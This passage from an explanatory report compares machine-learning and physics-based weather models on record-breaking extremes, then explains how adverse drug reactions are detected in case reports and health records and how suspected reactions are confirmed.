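Zhang and colleagues tested GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fudan University's FuXi, which are deterministic models, meaning each gives one forecast rather than an ensemble. They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather meant for daily operation. They compared the models with HRES, the physics-based model used for comparison in GraphCast's original test.

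Over the whole of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models forecast wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest error at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank after day five. The same pattern held in 2018 and across seasons and climate zones.

The learned models forecast too few records, and on record days they forecast heat and cold that were too mild. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and its forecasts for heat and wind records were only slightly too low. Zhang and colleagues write that the learned models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, and call this a structural problem.

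A lack of examples cannot be the whole reason that the operational version of GraphCast forecast the 2020 records worse than HRES did. That version had received extra training on ECMWF's analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

### The forecaster's dilemma

The way the researchers chose the cases may be another reason. Suppose tomorrow has a 10% chance of reaching a record 42°C and will otherwise reach 36°C. A model trained on squared error learns to forecast the average, 36.6°C. Over many such days, its mean squared error is 3.24, compared with 32.4 for a forecaster who always predicts 42°C. But on the days that reach 42°C, the model is off by 5.4°C and the forecaster is exactly right.

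If a test includes only the extreme events that happened, forecasters do best by predicting extremes too often, because the test leaves out their false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

The growth of error with the margin can have the same cause. Suppose a temperature's departure from normal is the sum of a predictable part and an independent, unpredictable part, both following a bell curve, and that a model forecasts the predictable part perfectly. On days when the departure is y, the forecast falls short by an average of

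shortfall = (1 − R²) × y

where R² is the share of the variation that the forecast explains. If R² is 0.9, the model is 1°C too low on days 10°C above normal and 1.5°C too low on days 15°C above. The shortfall grows in a straight line although the model has no cap at all. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, make this argument against the conclusion that learned models cannot extrapolate. The argument does not prove that they can, because a real cap would also produce a growing shortfall.

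Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran two further checks. In the first, they compared operational GraphCast with HRES only where both had forecast a record, so they chose cases by forecast rather than by outcome. In the second, they compared the models on both precision and recall, which takes false alarms into account. HRES did better in both checks.

When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, the temperature result depended on which dataset they used as ground truth. On heat and cold records two days ahead, all three learned models had lower errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the lowest errors when measured against ECMWF's operational analysis. For heat, this reversal remained even where both models had forecast the record. HRES's lead on the strength of record winds held with either dataset.

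Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, looked at how each model goes wrong. (Zhongwei Zhang, who led the earlier study, is one of the authors.) They used weather from 2022, which none of the models had trained on, and added Microsoft's Aurora. For heat records over land they found:

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast for each one observed |
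|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES caught the most heat records, but nearly two-thirds of the records it forecast did not occur. A test restricted to observed records ignores these false alarms and therefore favours HRES. Biegert and colleagues also used a score that includes false alarms, and HRES did considerably worse on it than all the learned models at longer lead times. That score is also biased, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. After a statistical adjustment for forecasting records too often or too rarely, the models were about equally informative. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), which applies a similar adjustment, finds GraphCast and FuXi the most informative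 in most settings.

There may be no single best model for forecasting records, because the choice depends on what protection costs, as in the comparison of HRES with AIFS. Forecasts can be checked against the observed weather, but someone still has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

An ensemble avoids much of this problem because it can give a record a 10% probability without forecasting either 36.6°C or 42°C. Physics World reports that the team behind the 2020 test is examining probabilistic models, and other groups have already published results.

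Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over all cases, including false alarms, where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if not. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

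The ground truth was again ECMWF's analysis, which both learned models had trained on. Neither side was consistently better when scored against ERA5 instead. ERA5 had 622,799 records in 2022 and the analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, which showed a smaller but more trustworthy gain than the analysis had. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records at the stations was 10% better three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead.

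Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on 2022 weather. They used a version of CRPS that scores only the part of each forecast beyond a threshold, and raised that threshold in steps up to two standard deviations past the old record. The standard deviation measures how much each place's monthly extreme varies from year to year. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record and 55% to 62% better at the highest threshold.

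This is weaker evidence of good extrapolation than it sounds, because only 28 observations passed the highest heat threshold, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. The learned models gained mostly on the other cases, where they gave less probability to extremes that did not happen. The physics-based ensemble had forecast such heat about eight times too often. On the 28 observations, WeatherNext 2's full forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones. The results for cold are stronger evidence, because at the highest threshold all four learned ensembles also did better on the extremes that occurred. The results for wind were mixed, and one small model did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout.

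Probabilistic training has not stopped models from underestimating cyclone winds either. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that a Functional Generative Network located storms better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 cyclones they could compare in 2025. But it and GenCast still underestimated peak winds, although neither was trained to forecast an average. Both were trained first on ERA5, in which cyclone winds are too weak, and then on ECMWF's sharper analysis, but their winds remained close to ERA5's. Part of their apparent failure to extrapolate may therefore come from reproducing errors in the training labels.

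### An ensemble of 7,424 forecasts

Learned models take little enough computing to run thousands of times, so researchers can also use them to search for extremes that might have happened. In *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) started 7,424 forecasts from each day of that June, July and August, using 29 separately trained networks and slightly varied starting states. For comparison, they extrapolated from ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble with extreme value theory, a statistical method for estimating rare maximums from a small sample. The learned ensemble produced heat beyond the extrapolated range across 30% of the world's land.

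The hottest of 7,424 forecasts will nearly always be hotter than the hottest of 50, even if the same model made them all, so producing hotter weather does not by itself show skill. Risser and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on how often the real temperature fell outside the ensemble's range. This happened for 5.8% of heat extremes with the physics-based ensemble and 0.6% with theirs.

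Ensemble size also affects that figure. In a perfectly calibrated ensemble of M members, the real temperature is hotter than all of them with probability 1/(M + 1), which is about 2% for 50 members and 0.013% for 7,424. Both ensembles missed more often than they should have, and the larger one missed at dozens of times its expected rate. The real temperatures came from ERA5, which the networks were also trained on, so the networks probably had an advantage.

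In earlier tests, the large ensemble was about as accurate as the physics-based one and about as reliable on extremes, which is better evidence of its skill. It is probably good at catching heat that 50 forecasts would miss. Its hottest forecasts are harder to trust because they describe days that never happened, so no record can confirm them. The ensemble also uses the type of network that lost the most signal in the Oroville test.

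### Where learned models lead and trail

For extremes within the training range, the 73 studies that Messori and colleagues reviewed show that learned models have the clearest advantage over physics-based models in predicting temperature, cyclone tracks and the position of large weather systems. Physics-based models tend to be better at predicting how intense an event becomes, including the peak winds of storms. The results for heavy rain are mixed. Learned models had lower errors for the movement of moisture at individual grid points, but the atmospheric rivers in the same forecasts (long bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain) were too small, too weak and too smooth.

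Only a few of the studies cover record-breaking events. Physics-based models did better in most of these, but nearly all of them tested deterministic machine-learning models trained to minimise squared error, which smooths extremes. The review also left out preprints, where much of the work on learned ensembles has appeared.

In December 2022 an unprecedented cold front crossed the American High Plains, and temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's timing and position better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models did not reproduce the extreme drop in temperature. The researchers who studied the front suspect that these models had picked up the usual speed of such fronts from past data, which would mean they succeeded on an ordinary part of the event.

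### Combining the two kinds of model

The most common hybrid runs a physics-based model first and then corrects its output with a learned model, which is trained on past forecasts paired with later observations. Because the physics-based model makes the main forecast, the hybrid can still predict weather outside the historical record, although the correction may fail in conditions absent from its training data.

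Messori and colleagues report large gains from this method. One network reduced the error of a high-resolution rainfall forecast by 13% to 16%, equivalent to more than a day of lead time. Another reduced the error in wind gust forecasts during storms in the north-eastern United States by 47%. At the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, correcting HRES forecasts reduced temperature errors by 48% and wind errors by 29% over mountainous ground. Most of these gains are measured against uncorrected physics-based forecasts, which are easier to beat than corrected ones.

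Wessel and colleagues also tested ECMWF's ensemble after a simple statistical correction. The corrected ensemble missed as few heat records as the learned ensembles, but its Brier score for forecasts three days ahead improved by 14%, compared with 24% for WeatherNext 2. Weather services use more elaborate corrections, which might do better.

The second kind of hybrid divides the work by scale. A learned model predicts the large air currents, which it does well, and a physics-based model calculates the local detail. Canadian researchers steered the large air currents in their physics-based model towards GraphCast's forecast and let the model's equations determine the smaller features. Forecasts improved without losing fine detail. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, another team ran a regional physics-based model and took the weather at the edges of its area from Pangu-Weather instead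 of the American GFS. This extended useful forecasts of where 400 millimetres of rain would fall from 3 days ahead to 8.5, though the team tested only one event.

Physics-based models could also supply the missing examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest training networks on simulated extremes, which can be far more severe than anything in ERA5. The labels would then carry the simulation's approximations of convection. Messori and colleagues say the idea remains largely untested for forecasting record-breaking weather. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) argues that learned models shift the need for physics-based modelling rather than remove it.

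The best live evidence for hybrids comes from forecasts several weeks ahead. In a real-time competition that ECMWF held in 2025, one entry applied learned corrections to both ECMWF's physics-based model and AIFS. That entry came first for every quantity and lead time, ahead of six national and international forecasting centres and of AIFS on its own.

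## How adverse drug reactions are found in reports and health records

A patient who falls ill after taking a drug might have fallen ill anyway, so a suspected drug reaction can't be checked just by waiting, as a weather forecast can. Programs that search for reactions therefore start from people's suspicions. They produce signals, which are pairs of a drug and a reaction it may have caused, for someone to investigate.

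### Why trials miss rare reactions

A new drug goes through randomised trials before regulators approve it, but the trials are too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in trials. The chance that none of them has liver failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 74%

About 30,000 patients would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and a single case could still be a coincidence. *A discovery and verification approach to pharmacovigilance using electronic healthcare data* (2024) adds that trials often exclude pregnant women, elderly people and patients with several illnesses, and follow patients only for a limited time. Many patients from these excluded groups take the drug once it is on sale, often for years.

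### What a case report contains

After a drug is approved, regulators find adverse reactions mainly through case reports from doctors, patients and drug companies. Each report describes one patient and ideally gives the patient's age and sex, the drugs taken, the drug under suspicion, the reaction, the dates and an account in ordinary words. According to *Vigilance News 36*, a bulletin from the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, a reporter only needs to suspect that the drug caused the reaction.

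The largest collection of adverse drug reaction reports is VigiBase, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs for the World Health Organization (WHO). It held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026, according to Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2025) in *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, counted 32.8 million reports in the US regulator's database on 11 March 2026, with about two million more arriving each year. Many reports are incomplete. In the FDA's database, 38.5% omit the patient's age and 12.4% omit the sex.

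Reading all of VigiBase at five minutes per report would take one person about 2,000 working years. About a hundred full-time readers could just keep up with the FDA's new reports. But someone would still have to count the reports to learn whether a drug and a reaction occur together more often than expected, because two similar reports might reach different readers a year apart.

### Comparing a drug with all the others

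Report counts cannot give the risk of a reaction, because nobody reports the patients who took a drug and were fine. Lakhan found 662,612 reports naming Humira, an arthritis drug, but this number depends on how many people take it and for how long. Researchers therefore look for disproportionality, which means a reaction makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports.

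The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Suppose a drug has 1,000 reports, of which 20 mention a certain reaction, while all other drugs together have 1,000,000 reports, of which 2,000 mention it. Then

PRR = (20 / 1,000) / (2,000 / 1,000,000) = 2% / 0.2% = 10

This does not mean the drug makes the reaction ten times as likely. If the drug had another 9,000 reports of nausea, the 20 cases would be 0.2% of its reports and the ratio would fall to 1, even though the 20 cases were the same.

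A close relative, the reporting odds ratio, divides odds instead of shares:

(20 / 980) / (2,000 / 998,000) ≈ 10.2

*Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (2021) describes this as the measure used by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator. The study flagged a pair if it had at least three reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval was at least 1. In the example, the interval runs from about 6.5 to 16, so the pair passes easily.

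Ratios become unreliable when the expected number of reports is tiny. If chance alone would produce 0.02 reports of a pair and one arrives, the ratio is 50, yet there is still only one report. The Uppsala centre's measure, the information component (IC), deals with this by adding half a report to both numbers:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

The score is a base-2 logarithm, so each extra point means the ratio has doubled. The single report would score log₂ 50, or 5.6, without the added halves, but scores log₂(1.5 / 0.52), or 1.5, with them. The drug with 20 reports of the reaction had an expected count of about two, so its score falls only from 3.3 to 3.0. Statisticians call this pull towards zero "shrinkage", and its effect gets smaller as reports accumulate.

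The centre also calculates a range within which the true value probably lies. In the 2021 study, a pair counted as a signal only if the lower end of the range was above zero. More reports make the range narrower. The lower end is about 2.3 for the drug with 20 reports of the reaction and about −2.3 for the drug with a single report, so the single report would not count as a signal.

Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011) explain in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery* that a test of statistical significance is not enough on its own because it does not separate large effects from small ones. In a database of millions of reports, even a trivial excess can be statistically significant.

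The IC came from a Bayesian neural network for generating signals, which Bate, Lindquist and colleagues at the Uppsala centre published in 1998. In that network, the IC was the strength of the link between a drug and a reaction. The network learned by counting how often the two appeared together, so the IC can now be calculated with one line of arithmetic. The choice of formula seems to matter little. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* cites several comparisons that found the four most common measures, including these three, broadly equivalent.

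### Duplicates

A patient, her doctor and the drug's manufacturer may all report the same case. If a medical journal describes it, every organisation that screens the journal may report it again. If 0.02 reports were expected, four copies of one case would raise the IC from 1.5 to 3.1 and the lower end of its range to about 1.4, so one patient would be enough to trigger an alert.

The Uppsala centre looks for duplicate reports with a program called vigiMatch. For the version that Barrett and colleagues describe, the labels came from people who judged whether pairs of reports were duplicates. The team had 282 known duplicate pairs from earlier work and labelled another 1,535 pairs. The program compares two reports on features such as age, sex, dates, drugs and reactions, and adds the results into a weighted score. A match on a rare drug counts for more than a match on paracetamol. The program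 also extracts dates from the written account.

A doctor then examined sets of 100 flagged pairs from each version of the program. For medicines, 54 of the new version's pairs were duplicates, compared with 41 of the old version's. For vaccines, 92 of the new version's pairs were duplicates, but the old version was not compared because it had raised too many false alarms to be usable. On lists of confirmed duplicates for medicines, the new version found 40% to 86% of the pairs and the old one found 24% to 53%.

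The biggest improvement was for countries whose reports differ from the global pattern. In one African country, the old version would have removed 5,679 of 19,042 reports as duplicates, but none of the 15 flagged pairs that the doctor checked were duplicates. The old version measured a drug's rarity by worldwide figures, so reports on different patients could look like duplicates if both took a drug that was common in that country but rare elsewhere. The new version uses each country's figures and would have removed 286 reports.

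Human judgement still limits the scores, because a second person who labelled the same pairs often disagreed with the doctor. Their agreement was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A person can judge any one pair of reports, often better than the program, but could never compare a new report with all of VigiBase. The version of the program in daily use compares about 70 million pairs a second, so it could do this in under a second.

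### Publicity and masking

News coverage, official warnings and lawsuits prompt people to report reactions they would otherwise have ignored. Suppose a newspaper story raises the 20 reports in the earlier example to 80. The drug now has 1,060 reports, the reaction makes up 7.5% of them, and the PRR rises from 10 to 38, even though the drug is no more dangerous than before.

Masking has the opposite effect. Suppose another product has 100,000 reports, and 18,000 of them mention the same reaction. With that product's reports included, 20,000 of the comparison group's 1,100,000 reports, or 1.8%, mention the reaction. The first drug's PRR then falls from 10 to 1.1, and its signal disappears.

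Covid-19 vaccines made masking a practical concern. When Barrett and colleagues removed reports about these vaccines from a 2023 copy of VigiBase, the database shrank from about 36 million reports to 29 million. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) lists a study of masking by Covid-19 reports among its working group's completed projects. Analysts can remove a product that masks others only if they already suspect it.

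### Ranking pairs by the quality of their reports

Disproportionality treats a detailed report and a nearly empty one alike. An experienced reviewer would not, and the Uppsala centre's vigiRank imitates some of the reviewer's preferences. For each pair of a drug and a reaction, it considers five things: how many reports are well documented, how many are recent, how many include a written account, how many countries they come from, and whether the pair is disproportionate. It gives each a weight derived from data, adds them to a constant, and converts the total t into a score:

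score = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

*vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) works through an invented drug-reaction pair with eight reports. The calculation starts with a constant of −3.45, and the five contributions bring the total to −1.45, which gives a score of 0.19. A pair with only disproportionality in its favour scores 0.023.

They tested vigiRank in the centre's real work, starting in May 2014. Staff reviewed pairs from the highest score downwards and passed the promising ones to experts, whose decisions on whether to announce a signal served as the ground truth. They compared the results with the centre's reviews from 2009 to 2013, when the centre chose pairs by disproportionality alone.

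| Method | Pairs reviewed | Sent to experts | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disproportionality, 2009–2013 | 1,592 | 215 | 19 (1.2%) |
| vigiRank, 2014 | 194 | 18 | 6 (3.1%) |

Reviewers looked at about 32 pairs per signal with vigiRank and 84 without it. This is a large reduction, but it is based on only six signals found with vigiRank. With five, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Staff and procedures had also changed between the two periods. Reviewers using vigiRank started from the highest-ranked pairs and stopped after 194, whereas under the old system they looked at every pair that crossed a threshold. Caster and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the gain.

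The test was still better than most because it used signals nobody had announced yet. Researchers more often score their methods on a reference set, a list of drug and reaction pairs they assume to be true or false. Doctors may report a well-known reaction because they know about it, which makes it easier to detect than a new one.

### Searching health records

Hospital records, insurance claims and pharmacy data include people who took a drug and came to no harm. A program can therefore estimate how often users fall ill and compare that rate with the rate among similar people who did not take the drug. But the reason a doctor prescribed the drug can distort this comparison. For example, patients who take a stomach-protecting drug may have more stomach bleeds than other people because their doctors already thought they were at risk.

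*An MCEM Framework for Drug Safety Signal Detection and Combination* (2018) combined FDA reports with insurance claims, in the hope that the two sources would have different faults. It tested the method on pairs of drugs and reactions already known to be true or false. A better method should rank the true pairs higher without raising the false ones. For bleeding in the upper gut, the combined method improved the rankings of potassium chloride, lactulose, itraconazole and loratadine in this way, compared with several methods that used one source or a simpler combination. Four drugs are only weak evidence of how the method would do on an unknown reaction.

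Pharmacies may also notice problems before anyone files a report. *Early potential safety signals for gliptins and gliflozins using real-world pharmacy data* (2026) applied an adapted version of the Uppsala method to data on two classes of diabetes drugs, collected in 2021 by a network of pharmacies in the Spanish region of Castilla y León. It compared the results with Spain's case reports from 2022 and 2024. This kind of comparison can test whether one source gives earlier warning than another, but a drug-reaction pair that appears in both may still be a false alarm.

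### Predicting reactions from networks of drugs

A new drug has few reports of its own, but it may resemble an older one that has thousands. *Towards early detection of adverse drug reactions* (2019) therefore links drugs with similar chemical structures. It calculates ordinary disproportionality scores from FDA reports, then spreads them along the links, so that a strong score for one drug raises the scores of similar drugs. *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* joins the IC to a network that gives a probability for any drug and reaction, including pairs with hardly any reports.

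Combinations of drugs are a harder problem because the 2,799 substances that European regulators screened in 2025 could form about 3.9 million pairs, far more than anyone could test in trials. In 2018 Marinka Zitnik, Monica Agrawal and Jure Leskovec at Stanford introduced Decagon, a graph network that predicts the side effects of drug pairs. Its graph links drugs to the proteins they act on, proteins to each other, and drugs to other drugs. Each link between two drugs stands for one side effect of taking them together. As in GraphCast, the network passes messages along the links, which gives each drug a list of numbers summarising its surroundings in the graph. Decagon then uses two drugs' lists to estimate how likely each side effect is.

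Zitnik and her colleagues hid some of the links between drugs, trained Decagon on the rest, and checked whether it gave the hidden links higher scores than random pairs. Decagon did better than the earlier methods they tried. However, the side effects came from a statistical analysis of FDA case reports, so a hidden link was a pattern in the reports rather than a confirmed reaction, and a model could score well by learning what people tend to report. Decagon's method was influential, and researchers still build on it. *DrugPred* (2026), for example, combines a graph network with a language model trained on clinical text.

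### Extracting reactions from text

Much of the evidence on drug reactions is in doctors' notes, journal articles and patients' posts. From a sentence such as "stopped ibuprofen after a stomach bleed", a language model can extract the drug and the reaction for a program to count. The usual test compares the model's output with the drugs and reactions that people have marked in a sample of texts. The model is then only doing what a careful reader could do, but it can cover far more text. Extraction also doesn't show whether the drug caused the reaction, since a sentence can be wrong about why somebody bled.

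The markings are expensive because making them takes medical training. Snorkel, a system from Stanford, replaces most of them with rules that experts write. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of finding sentences that say a chemical causes a disease. One rule labels a sentence "true" if "causes" appears between the chemical and the disease, in that order, and "false" if the order is reversed. Another looks the pair up in a database of known effects. A rule can also leave a sentence unlabeled.

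The rules are often wrong and often disagree, so Snorkel estimates how accurate each one is from how often they agree. A simple case shows how this can work without a single correct answer. Suppose three rules always vote, make mistakes independently, and are right with probabilities a, b and c, whichever answer is correct. For the first two,

2 × (share of sentences on which they agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

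and the same holds for the other pairs. If the first and second rules agree on 74% of sentences, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then

(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so a is 0.9, provided the rule is better than a coin toss. The others come out at 0.8 and 0.7. The calculation fails if two rules share their mistakes, for instance because both rely on the same faulty database. They would then agree often and look more accurate than they are. Snorkel tries to detect such dependence and correct for it.

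Snorkel then combines the votes into a probability for each sentence, and a neural network trains on these probabilities as labels. The network can learn other wordings used in causal claims, so it can recognise such claims in sentences that no rule labelled.

On four public datasets, which included medical text and images, Snorkel's models scored 153% higher on average than simpler methods based on rules, and came within 3.6% of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. The 153% gain is less impressive than it looks because, if the top score is 100, an average gain that large is possible only if some of the simpler methods scored below 40. The comparison with hand-labelled sets is more useful. In a separate test, experts built models 2.8 times faster by writing rules than with seven hours of hand labelling, and the models scored 45.5% higher.

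Stanford DAWN's *Snorkel and The Dawn of Weakly Supervised Machine Learning* describes a project with the FDA that used Snorkel to search scientific papers for drug reactions. Ratner and colleagues report an average gain of 110% over simpler methods across this project and one with the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Experts judged which rules made sense instead of judging every sentence, but Snorkel still needed a small hand-labelled set for development and another for testing.

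### Faster review or new discoveries

Most of these gains are in speed. vigiMatch, Snorkel and language models do work that a trained person could do on any single item, and researchers test them by taking that person's answer as correct. vigiRank reduces the number of pairs that expert reviewers have to examine for each signal, but they still decide what counts as a signal.

Disproportionality goes further, because no reader could tell from the reports alone that chance would produce 0.02 cases of a drug-reaction pair rather than two. It can reveal a pattern spread over twenty countries, with one or two cases in each. The method requires a computer to count cases but involves hardly any machine learning. Decagon and the similarity networks are more ambitious and try to predict reactions before anyone has reported them, but their tests mostly show that they can recover known reactions or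 patterns in old reports.

None of these studies asked reviewers to search the same reports without a program, so they cannot show how many signals people would have missed. Schaekermann and Homan claim that machine learning helped find reactions in more data than a human team could manage. This is fair as a statement about volume, but it does not support the idea that human judgement is irrelevant here, since people supply the initial suspicions and make the final decisions.

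### What the agencies run now

In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system to replace its separate reporting databases in stages. The drug and vaccine databases were among the first to be replaced, and those for medical devices, human food and tobacco were due to follow in May. The FDA said it had been processing about six million reports a year across seven databases, and that the new system would publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. It mentions AI tools only for preparing reports for analysis, by digitising them and blacking out personal details. The agency warns users of its dashboard that the data include many duplicates and that a report does not establish causation.

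The Uppsala centre adopted vigiRank as its main screening method in 2014 and has used vigiMatch for over a decade. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a large language model could recheck the pairs vigiMatch flags, to separate true duplicates from reports that are merely related. The model could be slower than vigiMatch because it would process only a tiny fraction of pairs.

The European Medicines Agency publishes the most detailed figures. By the end of 2025, its database, EudraVigilance, held 31.3 million reports about 17.9 million cases (one case can have several follow-up reports). That year, the agency and national regulators produced 14,555 statistical summaries for screening. The agency's own staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals, of which 68% came from screening the database and 27% from the scientific literature. They closed 894 as not valid, and 33 went on to the agency's expert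 safety committee.

In December 2025 the agency began using new screening software, and it has piloted AI for reviewing literature and judging individual cases. It also ended a trial in which drug companies monitored the database. Companies had sent in 61 signals on their own since 2018, and regulators eventually confirmed one.

The safety committee assessed 60 signals in 2025, including those from national regulators. They ranged from eyelash growth with the cancer drug afatinib to hospital admissions among elderly people who had received a chikungunya vaccine. The committee recommended changes to the official product information in response to 26 signals and was still working on 21 at the end of the year.

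## How a suspected drug reaction is confirmed

A thermometer can check a temperature forecast, but no instrument can record what caused an illness. Suppose a patient starts an antibiotic on Monday and her liver fails on Friday. To know whether the antibiotic was the cause, her doctor would have to see whether her liver would have failed without it, which nobody can observe.

Randomised trials are usually too small to show whether a drug causes a rare reaction, so regulators have to combine weaker evidence from doctors' judgements of single cases and comparisons between groups of patients.

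### Whether experts agree on a single case

To judge whether a drug caused an illness, a reviewer considers how soon the illness followed the drug, whether it eased when the patient stopped the drug, whether it returned when the patient took the drug again, and what else could explain it. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) describes two common methods for making this judgement. In the WHO-UMC system, which comes from the WHO and its Uppsala centre, the reviewer weighs the whole case and calls the drug's role certain, probable, possible or unlikely. Two further categories cover cases with too little information. Its guidelines deliberately leave room for judgement. On the Naranjo scale, the reviewer answers ten questions with "yes", "no" or "unknown". Each answer has a score, and the total determines whether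 the reaction is classed as definite, probable, possible or doubtful.

Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers with kappa, which allows for the cases on which two people would agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (1981), Naranjo and colleagues first had two physicians and four pharmacists judge 63 suspected reactions without the paper's scale. Any two raters chose the same category for only 38% to 63% of the cases, and kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. They agreed more once they used the scale.

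A list of questions does not always help, though. Mouton and colleagues compared the WHO-UMC system with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from Naranjo's questions. Four experienced reviewers judged 48 suspected reactions in patients admitted to South African hospitals. For each case, two of them used one method and two used the other. With the WHO-UMC system, the two reviewers chose the same category for 34 cases, or 71%. Chance would produce about 26%, so

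κ = (0.71 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.61

They agreed on only 22 cases when they used the flowchart, and kappa was 0.27. The tool's developers had reported a kappa of 0.43 when seven reviewers judged 37 published cases in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*.

The flowchart splits one judgement into several smaller ones, and people can disagree about those too. On one question, a single pharmacist gave seven of the nine "yes" answers. With both methods, one reviewer leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely".

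Agreement between judges using the same WHO-UMC categories has varied widely in other studies. In one hospital study, judges from several professions had a kappa of only 0.10. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* reports a kappa of 0.76 for three experts who judged 337 drugs in FDA reports. These experts had first missed their target of 0.50 in a practice round of five reports, then discussed their differences and agreed on how to interpret the rules. In a similar study, *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, three experts also failed their first practice round and later reached 0.75.

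Both studies used the experts' answers as the ground truth for scoring language models. Practice clearly makes such labels more consistent, but it may not make them more accurate, because three people who adopt the same rule will make the same mistakes, and there is no biopsy or thermometer reading to reveal them.

Experts tend to agree least when the evidence is unclear, which is when a reliable label would be most useful. When five senior experts rated 150 suspected reactions on a scale from 0 to 1, their overall kappa was 0.20. It was 0.40 for reactions they ruled out and close to zero for those they thought unlikely or doubtful.

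### Lists of reactions taken as true or false

Researchers score a detection method against reference sets, which supply the many answers they need. A widely used one comes from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), an American research programme. According to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, it has 165 true and 234 false drug-condition pairs, which cover 181 drugs and four conditions: kidney injury, liver injury, heart attack and bleeding in the upper gut. OMOP drew the pairs from the medical literature and from product labels, the official information that accompanies a drug.

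False pairs are harder to choose than true ones. Hardly anyone runs a study to show that a drug does not cause a particular illness, so "false" usually means that nobody has published evidence of a link. OMOP also treated weak evidence inconsistently. If the only evidence for a pair was case reports, OMOP counted the pair as true if a certain textbook cited them and false otherwise.

Researchers later checked the 233 false pairs in OMOP's 2013 version against the literature. They found that 21 broke OMOP's own rules and that another 19 had some published evidence of a link. Together these are 17% of the total.

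Errors of this size can badly distort a method's score. Suppose a method has 80% sensitivity, meaning it flags 80% of real reactions, and 95% specificity, meaning it leaves 95% of false pairs unflagged. If all 40 doubtful pairs are real reactions, the method will flag about 32 of them, along with about 10 of the 193 truly false pairs. All 42 count as false alarms among the 233 pairs, so the method's specificity appears to be 82%. A worse method that missed the 40 reactions would appear more accurate on these pairs.

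Other reference sets also count a reaction as false when evidence for it is missing. For *A reference set of clinically relevant adverse drug-drug interactions*, a program combined two drugs and a reaction at random and searched PubMed, an index of medical papers. If the search returned nothing, the combination counted as false. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* used a stricter rule, under which a reaction could serve as a false example for a drug only if it was not on the label of any drug in the same class. This helps exclude reactions that the drug probably shares with others in its class, although the labels for a whole class can be incomplete.

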